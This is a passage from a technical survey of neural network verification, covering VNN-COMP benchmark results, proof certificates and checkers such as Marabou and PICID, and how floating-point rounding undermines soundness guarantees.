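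The real set has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with three terms per clause, 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses as variables. The set also tests whether a tool can prove anything, because half the answers are "unsat". A test made only of planted counterexamples can't check this, since a tool that always timed out would pass it.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 formulas correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. SobolBox, the sampling tool, had 10 correct answers and 33 penalties. It received no credit for any "unsat", although that was the correct answer for half the formulas, so the penalties probably came from faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Near misses are easy to produce here, since an input of a = 0.999999 makes y₂ slightly positive and fails an exact check. By 2026,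 SobolBox had a separate search mode for true-or-false inputs, which rounds its samples, and it found 49 of the 50 counterexamples without a penalty.

### Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The correct verdict must be the same for both versions. Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know either answer, only how the two must be related. For instance, a sine function should return the same value for x and π − x.

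ReluSplitter works on stable neurons, the ones that stay active or inactive throughout the region, so that the verifier never has to split on them. A simple identity shows how such a rewrite is possible. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. Then ReLU(z) is just z, and

*z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).*

Both ReLUs on the right have inputs between −1 and 1, so the verifier can't determine in advance whether either is active. Two neurons that could each be active or inactive have replaced one whose state was fixed, and the output is the same apart from rounding.

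Li and Nguyen proposed the tool mainly because many existing problems had become too easy or too hard to separate modern verifiers. It also tests soundness by forcing a verifier to build a longer proof of something it may already have proved more simply. If the verifier returns "unsat" for one version of a problem and a valid counterexample for the other, the "unsat" is false, and no second verifier is needed to show it. But a verifier that misreads a specification will pass if it makes the same mistake on both versions. An attack will also usually find the same counterexample in both versions, so the proof code never runs.

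### Results in the 2026 competition

The table gives each tool's number of credited "unsat" verdicts, credited "sat" verdicts and penalties, taken from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool has no listed result. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds without splitting.

| Tool | SAT ReLU (100 problems) | SoundnessBench (60) | ReluSplitter (120) |
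|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 45 / 1 | 96 / 24 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 39 / 0 | 96 / 24 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 8 | 84 / 24 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 7 / 0 | 70 / 24 / 0 |
| CORA | 50 / 49 / 1 | 14 / 0 / 0 | – |
| ACT | 1 / 50 / 0 | – | 90 / 18 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 / 34 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 24 / 0 |

The strongest tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered every SAT ReLU and ReluSplitter problem without a penalty, and none of the seven tools received a penalty on ReluSplitter. ACT received credit for all 200 transformer proofs but proved only one of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas. This is a reason to test ACT on transformers with planted counterexamples, though it doesn't show that its transformer proofs are wrong, because the two kinds of problem are very different.

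The penalties are harder to interpret, because the tables don't separate false verdicts from invalid counterexamples. CORA's single penalty on SAT ReLU must be for a satisfiable formula, since CORA proved all 50 of the unsatisfiable ones. NeuralSAT's eight penalties on SoundnessBench could be either kind.

The organisers have also not yet scored tools against the known answers, though the 2026 report still lists this as an idea to explore. For now, a tool that wrongly answers "unsat" on SoundnessBench loses points only if a rival finds the planted counterexample, and the networks are trained to keep it hidden. The 2025 report stated that every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample, and that any "unsat" probably indicated a bug. Yet under the exact check, other problem sets account for at least 61 of the 62 penalties in the main part of that competition, so at most one can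 have come from SoundnessBench. This could mean that the tools were sound, or that nobody found the counterexamples that would have proved them wrong. The check was stronger in 2026, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the 60 problems.

### Objections to the method

The problems in SoundnessBench are tiny, with no input longer than 75 numbers, whereas the image classifiers in the competition take thousands. Zhou and colleagues defend this by comparing their approach to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program simple artificial inputs because these expose bugs efficiently. They add that larger networks would mostly produce timeouts or unsupported cases, which provide no evidence about soundness. This defense is convincing for faults in how a tool handles a type of layer, since those can appear at any size, but less so for faults that appear only in very long proofs or when a large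 network uses up the machine's memory.

The planted counterexamples are also unusual. Zhou and colleagues measured how far they lie from the nearest input that the network classifies correctly, and on two networks the average distances were 0.00026 and 0.00073. They say attacks miss the counterexamples because these distances are so small. The counterexamples are very probably real rather than products of rounding, because training aims for a lead of 0.01 in the scores, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the rounding step for numbers near 1 in single precision. But they are all of one kind, a small pocket near a corner of the region in a network trained to be robust everywhere else, so a verifier could handle them correctly and still fail on other kinds.

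As attacks improve, they may find the hidden counterexamples. The team's answer is to replace PGD with a stronger attack in the training procedure and produce new networks.

Developers could also learn the answers, because the benchmark and code are public and the 2025 competition report disclosed the verdict for the whole set. A tool gets no credit for answering "sat" without a valid counterexample, but a developer who knows that "unsat" is wrong can make the tool return "unknown" and hide the fault. Including problems without planted counterexamples makes this harder, and the 2026 set again seems to mix them with problems that have planted ones, since five tools each received credit for 14 "unsat" verdicts. A better defence is to train new networks with the same method and keep the planted counterexamples private. Anyone can do this with Zhou and colleagues' code.

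Some of these tests come from teams that also build verifiers. SoundnessBench shares authors with α,β-CROWN, and its worst results concern Marabou, a rival tool. ReluSplitter comes from the group behind NeuralSAT. This matters less than it might, because anyone can run a network on a planted counterexample and see that the property fails. SoundnessBench also found a fault in α,β-CROWN, and its test cases helped the developers fix it. Affiliation could still influence which layers and network designs a team chooses to test, and a fault in an untested design would go unnoticed. SAT ReLU offers some protection against this, since Manino helped to organise the 2026 competition but did not enter a tool.

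No set of test problems can show that a verifier has no faults, and Zhou and colleagues offer theirs as a sanity check for developers who change a tool or extend it to new kinds of network. An engineer can make the test more relevant to a particular network by training decoys with the same types of layer, planting counterexamples in them, and running the same version of the verifier with the same settings. A false "unsat" on a decoy is a good reason to distrust the tool on the real network. The absence of false "unsat" results is weaker evidence in the tool's favor, and only counts if the verifier also finished some proofs on similar networks. Even then, it is not direct evidence that an "unsat" for the real network is correct.

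## The case for demanding proofs that can be checked

Tests on decoy networks can't show that one particular "unsat" is correct, so some researchers want the verifier to produce a proof certificate with every "unsat". A separate program, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects the certificate. If a sound checker accepts it, the "unsat" is correct even if the verifier has bugs. An engineer could rely on such a result even from a tool as new as Vibecheck, if it produced certificates.

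The precedent comes from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A satisfying assignment is easy to check, but users once had to trust a solver that answered "unsat", meaning that no such assignment exists. Developers then adopted standard formats for recording each fact a solver derives, ending with a contradiction. Researchers wrote checkers for these formats and proved some of them correct. The main track of the annual SAT Competition now gives no credit for an "unsat" answer without a proof. VNN-COMP has no such rule yet, though its organisers again named one as a longer-term goal in 2026.

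Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to prove the whole of a mature verifier correct, though doing so would make certificates unnecessary. She holds that a useful checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and that its developers must be able to give strong guarantees that its code is correct.

### How a certificate rules out a counterexample

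*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to produce certificates, making it the first verifier to do so. The certificate is a tree that mirrors the verifier's case splits. At each branching point, one neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other. Each leaf is a case that needed no further splitting, and it stores a short arithmetic proof that the case contains no counterexample.

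The two-neuron network from earlier needs only two leaves. Let *a* = ReLU(x) and *b* = ReLU(−x), so that y = a + b. The verifier looks for an x between −1 and 1 with y at least 1.5, and it splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is active, x is at least 0 and a equals x. The second neuron must then be inactive, so b is 0 and y equals x. This leaf contains three constraints that matter:

*x ≤ 1*

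*y − x ≤ 0*

*−y ≤ −1.5*

The left sides add up to 0, because every variable cancels, and the right sides add up to −0.5. A counterexample in this case would make 0 ≤ −0.5 true, so none exists. In the other leaf, y equals −x, and the constraints −x ≤ 1, y + x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.5 add up to the same contradiction.

Sometimes a constraint has to count more than once. If the network returned 2x and the limit were 3, the checker would have to double x ≤ 1 before adding it to y − 2x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −3, which gives 0 ≤ −1. The leaf therefore stores a multiplier for each constraint. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict one another. If A v ≤ b stands for all the constraints on a list of variables v, the system has no solution exactly when some list of multipliers λ satisfies

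*λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.*

No multiplier may be negative, because that would reverse an inequality. The variables must cancel in the sum, and the right side must be negative. Finding the multipliers means solving a linear problem, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. Marabou's main algorithm, simplex, adds multiples of equations together, so the verifier can record the multipliers as it runs.

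Marabou's certificates use a variant that stores multipliers only for the equations and leaves the limits on single variables to the checker. In the first leaf, the equation is x − y = 0. Within the limits x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, the largest value of x − y is −0.5, so the equation cannot hold. The variant tolerates small errors in the multipliers because, if rounding leaves a tiny multiple of some variable uncancelled, the checker can bound that remainder with the variable's own limits.

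In the example, the conclusion that b is 0 depends on how a ReLU works and cannot be derived by adding inequalities. A certificate records such a step as a bound-tightening lemma, which consists of multipliers that prove a bound on one side of the ReLU and the name of the rule that derives a bound on the other side. Here the multipliers would prove that −x is at most 0, and the rule would be that a ReLU with no positive input returns 0. Another rule derives a bound on the input from a bound on the output. If a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input, even if the verifier's previous upper bound on the input was 7. The checker rejects any rule that is not on its fixed list.

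Verifiers also tighten many limits using only linear arithmetic, often thousands of times in one run. Storing a proof of every change would fill memory with steps that the final contradiction never uses. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its upper limit, and overwrite each list when its limit improves.

The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. At each branching point, it confirms that the two cases together cover everything the neuron can do. It tests each lemma against the permitted rules and recomputes the contradiction at each leaf. It does not have to choose which neuron to split or search for a good bound, and those tasks account for much of a verifier's complexity.

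### The first certificates and a verified checker

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned "unsat" on 113 of 180 queries, and the resulting certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. It accepted 97 of the 113 certificates in full, and most of the other 16 had only a few bad leaves. The team gave the 77 rejected cases to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver, which showed in under 20 seconds each that they contained no counterexample. Marabou's verdicts were right, although some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

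This division of labour is useful in itself, because SMT solvers that are too slow for a whole network can still handle the few small cases on which a faster tool's arithmetic fails.

Recording certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original verification. The total slowdown for a user is larger, because the 5.7% doesn't include the speed lost when the team switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that proof mode still supports only some of the tool's features.

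The checker of 2022 met Komendantskaya's first condition but not the second. It was an unverified C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Imandra computes with exact numbers, and the team could prove the checker correct and run it in the same language. Komendantskaya, who worked on the project, calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The new checker is slower because it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, and this limits it to small networks.

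### How much a certificate should spell out

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) introduced a format that makes certificates much shorter but leaves more work to the checker. A certificate lists only which neurons are active or inactive in each leaf, with no multipliers or lemmas. For the two-neuron network, the proof would have two cases, "first neuron active" and "first neuron inactive". The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, rebuilds the constraints of each case from the network, and uses Gurobi to check whether they have a solution.

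Any tool that splits on neurons already keeps such a list, whatever method it uses to compute bounds, so the format suits the fast verifiers. The team adapted both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce it. Their test set had 400 problems on 16 ReLU networks, the largest with 1.7 million parameters. NeuralSAT and the new checker together finished 363 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while Marabou and its checker finished 70. The comparison doesn't isolate the proof format, because Marabou is also the slower verifier and may often have failed before producing a proof to check. The new checker's acceptance rate is more informative. Across two configurations of each adapted verifier, it accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs they produced.

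The checker has about 800 lines of code, while each of the two verifiers has about 20,000. But that count leaves out Gurobi, a large commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic and doesn't let outsiders inspect its code. Duong and colleagues reply that proof checkers commonly rely on a few trusted outside tools, and that a user could run several solvers to guard against an error in one. Marabou's false transformer proofs show why some researchers want proofs that need no optimiser, although this checker doesn't pose the quadratic problems suspected in that case.

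*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) writes out every step instead. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that manages the case splits and already produces proofs. When Marabou closes a case, PICID uses the multipliers to find which splits the contradiction depended on, and the SAT solver then avoids every later case that repeats them. PICID merges the logical and arithmetical steps into one proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, a checker built by a separate group, can then test the proof in exact arithmetic. Nobody has proved Carcara correct, but other tools can translate Alethe proofs for Isabelle, a long-established proof assistant.

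| Work | What the certificate records | Checker | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isac and colleagues (2022) | splits, multipliers, lemmas | C++ program | floating-point |
| Desmartin and colleagues | splits, multipliers, lemmas | Imandra program, proved correct | exact |
| Duong and colleagues | splits only | Python program that calls Gurobi | floating-point |
| PICID | splits, multipliers, lemmas | Carcara, not proved correct | exact |

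The team tested PICID on four problem sets from VNN-COMP, with networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons. The team reports that more than 99% of the proofs passed, but this figure excludes verdicts for which no check could finish. On 16 processor cores, PICID returned "unsat" 598 times, and Carcara fully accepted the proofs for 527 of those verdicts (88%). PICID settled another 54 queries during preprocessing, the simplification before the main search, and wrote no proof for them. Carcara ran out of time or memory on 12 proofs and rejected two. The remaining three contained "holes", steps that PICID marks as unproved because Marabou's multipliers failed a test.

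One of the holes hid a real error. On a problem from Cersyve, a set of control-system networks, PICID returned "unsat" although a counterexample existed. The hole marked the part of the search where the mistake could have occurred, so a user who insisted on a complete proof would not have relied on the verdict. The Cersyve case is a good reason to treat an incomplete proof as "unknown" until an exact solver has filled the holes, even though every rejected leaf in the 2022 experiment turned out to be harmless.

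Producing detailed proofs also slows verification. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT returned "unsat" 135 times and took 76 seconds on average, while PICID did so 110 times and took 618 seconds on average. But more of PICID's proofs passed checking. Carcara accepted 98 of them, while NeuralSAT's own checker accepted 58 of NeuralSAT's.

### Making certificates smaller

The most serious practical problem with detailed certificates is their size. On ACAS Xu, the average Marabou proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, counting both leaves and lemmas. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), Marabou had 16 gigabytes of memory and ran out on 57 of the 180 queries.

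Most of this material was unnecessary. A verifier derives lemmas before they are needed because it has no way to predict which will help. The team's method starts from each contradiction, works backwards to find the lemmas used to reach it, and deletes the others. It then looks for lemmas that were used but aren't needed. Suppose the specification for the two-neuron network only required y to stay below 2.5. With the lemma that b is 0, the first leaf would give 0 ≤ −1.5. Without it, the checker could use the original limit b ≤ 1 and still reach a contradiction, 0 ≤ −0.5, so the lemma could be deleted.

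Across six problem sets, the method with the best overall results shrank proofs by 37% to 82% but slowed verification by 7% to 20%. The average ACAS Xu proof fell to about 53,000 lists, and the average time to check one fell from 66 seconds to 8. Smaller proofs also let the verifier solve more problems. Deleting the unused lemmas was enough to end the memory failures on ACAS Xu and raise the number of "unsat" verdicts from 82 to 107.

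A more ambitious idea is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) builds on a technique in CORA that merges neurons with similar ranges and widens the next layer's values to cover the error. Every output of the original network then lies within the range that the smaller one allows. One part of the certificate shows that the smaller network satisfies the specification, and the other shows that the merging was sound. If both parts are correct, the original network satisfies the specification too. The team has worked out the rules but left the implementation and measurements to future work, so the space savings are still unknown.

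*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) requires the verifier to export each multiplier in the certificate as an exact fraction, which a checker can test without rounding. The verifier may still use rounded arithmetic internally. Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The first leaf of the two-neuron example, with variables x and y, uses exactly three. The paper contains worked examples but no experiments. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), proposes a verifier built around such certificates and outlines how to test it, but also reports no results.

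### Proving the verifier correct instead

A few teams have built verifiers simple enough that the whole program can be proved correct. Users then don't need a certificate for each verdict, because the proof covers every answer the program could give.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* does this for robustness alone. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a network's output can change. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap between any two scores by at most L × d. If the correct class leads every other by more than L × ε at the centre of the region, then every input within ε of the centre receives the same classification. This calculation is far simpler than branch and bound, but it can be too crude. For the two-neuron network, multiplying the limits for each layer gives L = 2. Since y is 0 at x = 0, the method proves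 only that y is at most 2. Simple intervals give a bound at least as good, and neither bound shows that y stays below 1.5. Isac and colleagues accordingly describe the certifier as reliable but incomplete.

Work from 2026 covers more general properties. Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger wrote the Rocq-NN-Roll prover in the proof assistant Rocq and used Rocq to prove it correct. The prover handles hyperproperties, which can compare a network's behaviour on different inputs, but according to a revised version of *PICID*, it works only on networks of a few neurons.

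*TorchLean* (2026) combines the two approaches in Lean, a proof assistant. A developer writes the network in Lean, and the framework gives it a single formal meaning that applies whether Lean runs the network, computes bounds for it or checks a certificate about it. TorchLean includes interval and linear bound propagation and an explicit model of floating-point arithmetic. It can also take results from outside tools, including the CROWN family, without treating them all as proved. It separates the claims that Lean has checked from the assumptions that remain outside Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects every proof step. This separation may be as valuable to a safety engineer as the proofs, because it lists what still has to be trusted.

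### Where certificates are missing and what they take on trust

Minimisation can't keep every certificate short unless NP equals coNP, but defenders can answer that the worst case matters less than the networks engineers actually verify. A verifier that finishes within an hour can't have taken unmanageably many steps, and a machine can check separate leaves in parallel. The memory failures on ACAS Xu came largely from unneeded lemmas. Still, checking can be the bottleneck. In PICID's results on ACAS Xu, it took about 17 minutes on average, longer than the verification itself, partly because Carcara used a single processor thread.

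A stronger objection is that certificates are available for only a limited range of networks. PICID supports only ReLU. Marabou's certificates extend to other piecewise-linear functions, but not to smooth functions such as tanh. No tool described here writes a certificate for a vision transformer. SoundnessBench exposed Marabou's false proofs on these unsupported kinds of network, so certificates are available mainly where verifiers already have the best record. They still have some value there, because rounding can cause errors even in a ReLU verifier, as the Cersyve error shows.

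There has also been little progress in getting certificates from the fastest tools, which compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on graphics processors. Isac and colleagues say that the symbolic methods behind this speed are intrinsically hard to prove. In the small two-neuron network, however, a linear bound converts easily into multipliers. The line (z + 1)/2 gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these to y = a + b and y ≥ 1.5 produces 0 ≤ −0.5 without any split. Gokavarapu's rules allow this kind of line. The difficulty is in the engineering, since a fast verifier would have to save the lines and multipliers for every layer and every case, then correct any errors from single-precision rounding. Duong and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the arithmetic to their checker, but the networks they tested are still much smaller than the largest in the competition.

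A valid proof can still be about the wrong problem. The checker needs the network and the specification as constraints, which a program has to translate from the ONNX and VNN-LIB files. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the official ONNX documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence that doesn't define the calculation. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently without either violating the standard. In Marabou and PICID, the proof covers even less of the process, because preprocessing alters the constraints before the recorded proof begins. NeuralSAT's penalties in 2023 came from misread constraints, and a proof based on the same misreading would have passed every check.

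The best protection is for the checker to read the original files with its own code, so that a mistake goes unnoticed only if both programs make it. The checker by Duong and colleagues comes close, since its proofs omit the weights and it reads them from the ONNX file. A translator is also much simpler than a verifier, so developers could reasonably hope to prove one correct once the formats are precisely defined. VNN-LIB 2.0 now defines the format for specifications, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that an ONNX working group is preparing a version of the network format for safety-related systems. Most certificates would still describe a network that uses exact arithmetic, which differs slightly from the arithmetic of the program that runs.

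If VNN-COMP required proofs for every problem set today, it would have to drop the transformers and probably the largest image classifiers. It could start with the smaller ReLU sets, since α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou already have versions that produce proofs for such networks. The organisers would first have to agree on a proof format and decide whether to accept a checker that relies on Gurobi.

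## The case for verifying the deployed program

Even a certificate that passes every check usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network normally uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds after almost every operation, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the network in the proof. Some researchers therefore want to verify the deployed program, because every verifier could correctly return "unsat" for the mathematical network while the program still violates the specification.

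*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. Comparing these tools' answers can't expose the assumption, because they all make it. Tests with known answers rarely expose it either, because a planted counterexample typically violates the property by far more than rounding could explain.

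Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either verifying the program itself or continuing to verify the idealised network and proving that its guarantees extend to the program.

### How rounding changes a result

Single precision, the default format in the main machine-learning libraries, keeps 24 significant binary digits. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53 digits and has no such trouble with a number of this size. The same sum therefore has two answers:

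*2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision.*

Double precision fails in the same way at 2⁵³, where the answer also depends on the order of the operations:

*(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.*

A neuron may add thousands of products. An ONNX file doesn't have to specify the order of these additions, and software libraries choose the order that runs fastest on the hardware. On a graphics processor, the order can change between runs because it depends on which parts of the calculation finish first.

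Rounding can also make a property proved for real numbers false for the program. In real arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of single-precision inputs for which the computed value does decrease. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, and at the slightly larger x = 15.00000286 it is about 0.93749994.

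### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier also rounds its arithmetic, so it can make mistakes even about the idealised network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to an outside solver, on small networks designed to provoke rounding errors. A counterexample existed in each of 8,500 settings, and MIPVerify missed it every time, whether it used the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX or the open-source GLPK. A very small change to the weights stopped this attack, but the team expected that others were possible.

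Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour images that they had made robust by adversarial training. For some images, MIPVerify certified that the network was robust in a surrounding region, but the network misclassified another image in that region when run in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They searched for these misclassified images separately for each of five PyTorch convolution methods, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors, because the methods rounded differently. These results don't show which program was at fault, because both MIPVerify's search and PyTorch's run of the network involved rounding.

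Simpler methods have the same weakness. Some tools report a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the classification can't change. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, found that rounding can make the reported radius slightly too large. It also found counterexamples inside the certified radius for linear models and for a network checked by a prominent verifier.

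The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT has a mode that does this, but it runs only on CPUs and users can switch it off for speed, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024). PyRAT's entry in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues describes the tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic, but adds that it uses GPUs for larger ReLU networks. Its proofs on those networks presumably lacked this protection.

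In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) measured how many problems verifiers could settle with and without sound rounding. They gave several verifiers nine of the SAT ReLU problems, whose networks are built from logical formulas, with five minutes for each. They switched off the tools' built-in attacks so that the tools had to rely on their proof code. PyRAT's sound mode settled one problem. On a graphics processor, without sound rounding, PyRAT settled three, but two of its answers were false "unsat" verdicts. JET, Tsao and Talbot's own solver, uses outward rounding on graphics processors as well. It settled only two problems but gave no wrong answers.

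α,β-CROWN gave false "unsat" verdicts on the same two problems as PyRAT, although it had answered the whole SAT ReLU set correctly in the competition. There it had used attacks and a mixed-integer solver, and Tsao and Talbot ran its default branch and bound instead. The result is a good reason to test a verifier with its attacks disabled. It is weaker evidence about rounding, because every counterexample in this problem set lies exactly on the boundary, where the output y₁ equals 1 and the specification asks for at least 1. A tool that treated "at least 1" as "more than 1" would give the same false verdict without any rounding error.

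### Correct bounds on the wrong network

Outward rounding makes a verifier reliable about the idealised network, but the deployed program can still behave differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity centre *No Soundness in the Real World* on this distinction. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds always contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. It has practical soundness if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, including on hardware that varies the order of operations. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval bounds and their more refined variants.

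For example, suppose a verifier computes the sum from earlier, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, from left to right in single precision with outward rounding. The exact result of the first addition lies between two representable numbers, 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so the verifier keeps both as limits. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives the interval [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the answer of a program that adds in the same order, 0.

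If the verifier instead adds 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first, nothing needs rounding and it obtains [1, 1]. This interval is a perfect bound on the exact answer but excludes the 0 that the program returns. A verifier working in double precision also gets [1, 1], in either order.

Simple interval bounds can avoid this by using the program's precision and order of operations, but better methods can't easily do the same because they rearrange the calculation. In the two-neuron network, linear bound propagation proved the property without a split because x cancelled out of the formula before the verifier computed anything. The deployed program computes both neurons, rounds where necessary, and adds them, without cancelling x first.

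A verifier could also allow for every possible order of addition. When a computer adds n numbers, the standard textbook bound on the error is about (n − 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of their sizes and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. Here n is 3 and S is about 2²⁵, so the error is at most about 4. The resulting interval, roughly [−3, 5], covers every order but is much wider than [1, 1]. In a deep network, the extra width grows from layer to layer, and many true properties become impossible to prove. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is a much harder computational problem than theoretical soundness.

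They also tested well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on where they ran. The networks behaved as specified under the arithmetic the verifiers assumed, but differently under another precision or order of operations. None of the verifiers detected the difference. The experiment shows what an attacker could do, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary networks fail, because these networks were designed to be malicious.

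Murray, a co-author of the formally verified robustness certifier, uses it to give a cleaner example of the gap. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. Murray nevertheless found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers. In every case the certifier declared an image robust within some distance, which was true of the idealised network, but the network running in single precision classified another image within that distance differently.

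### Verifying the code itself

The most direct response is to translate the network into ordinary source code and use a software verifier, a general-purpose tool for proving properties of programs. These tools analyze the code using the number formats and operations it specifies. They have a long record on conventional software, and engineers use them in industry.

Manino and colleagues tested how well software verifiers work on neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The team knew the right answer to nearly every problem in advance. For functions of one number, they could test every one of the roughly four billion single-precision inputs. For other problems, they constructed the code so that the answer was known, or ran the C program to confirm that a counterexample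 worked. For the safe problems taken from VNN-COMP, they had to trust the verdicts of neural network verifiers.

Eight software verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

| Software verifier | Correct verdicts | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
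| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The 3% error rate is less serious than it sounds because 215 of the 225 wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify a faulty program. All ten false proofs came from PeSCo, on networks built from logical formulas. The low number of correct answers is the bigger problem. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about single layers but under 10% in every category of complete networks. Of the 331 problems taken from VNN-COMP, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. These networks have only a few hundred neurons, which current neural network verifiers handle routinely.

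Manino and colleagues give two main explanations. One is scale, since a software verifier has to track the rounding of every multiplication and addition, without the specialised methods that neural network verifiers use to avoid most of the splitting. The other is poor support for functions in C's mathematical library, such as the exponential. The C standard leaves their exact rounding to each implementation, so a verifier without the library's code has to rely on assumptions about their results. When the team supplied that code for the 180 problems that needed it, almost all of the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on those problems disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more of the problems, but most of the answers were wrong.

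The benchmark has already led to repairs. Before the benchmark's first version appeared, ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts on the problems now in version 2.0. The developers traced many of them to a proof method whose fault nobody had noticed, and the 2024 version of ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts. (Everyone who wrote the benchmark works on ESBMC, though they tested the tool without modifications.) Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC solved 162 problems in 2024, 231 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, with ten wrong verdicts in 2025 and none in 2026.

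Even a successful proof about C code may not cover the program in use. Manino and colleagues produced the code with converters designed for microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and sensors. If a network runs on a microcontroller, the verified code can be the deployed code, apart from changes made by the compiler. A network that runs on a graphics processor uses different software with a different order of operations, so the proof would again be about another program.

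### Extending a proof to the rounded network

Cordeiro and colleagues' other remedy is to prove something about the idealised network and then show that rounding can't overturn it. Murray does this for robustness. The original certifier accepts an image if the correct class leads every other by more than L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Murray's version requires

*lead > L × ε + E,*

where E is a proved limit on how much rounding can distort the comparison, both at the image itself and at every other input within ε. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, although the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without a correctness proof.

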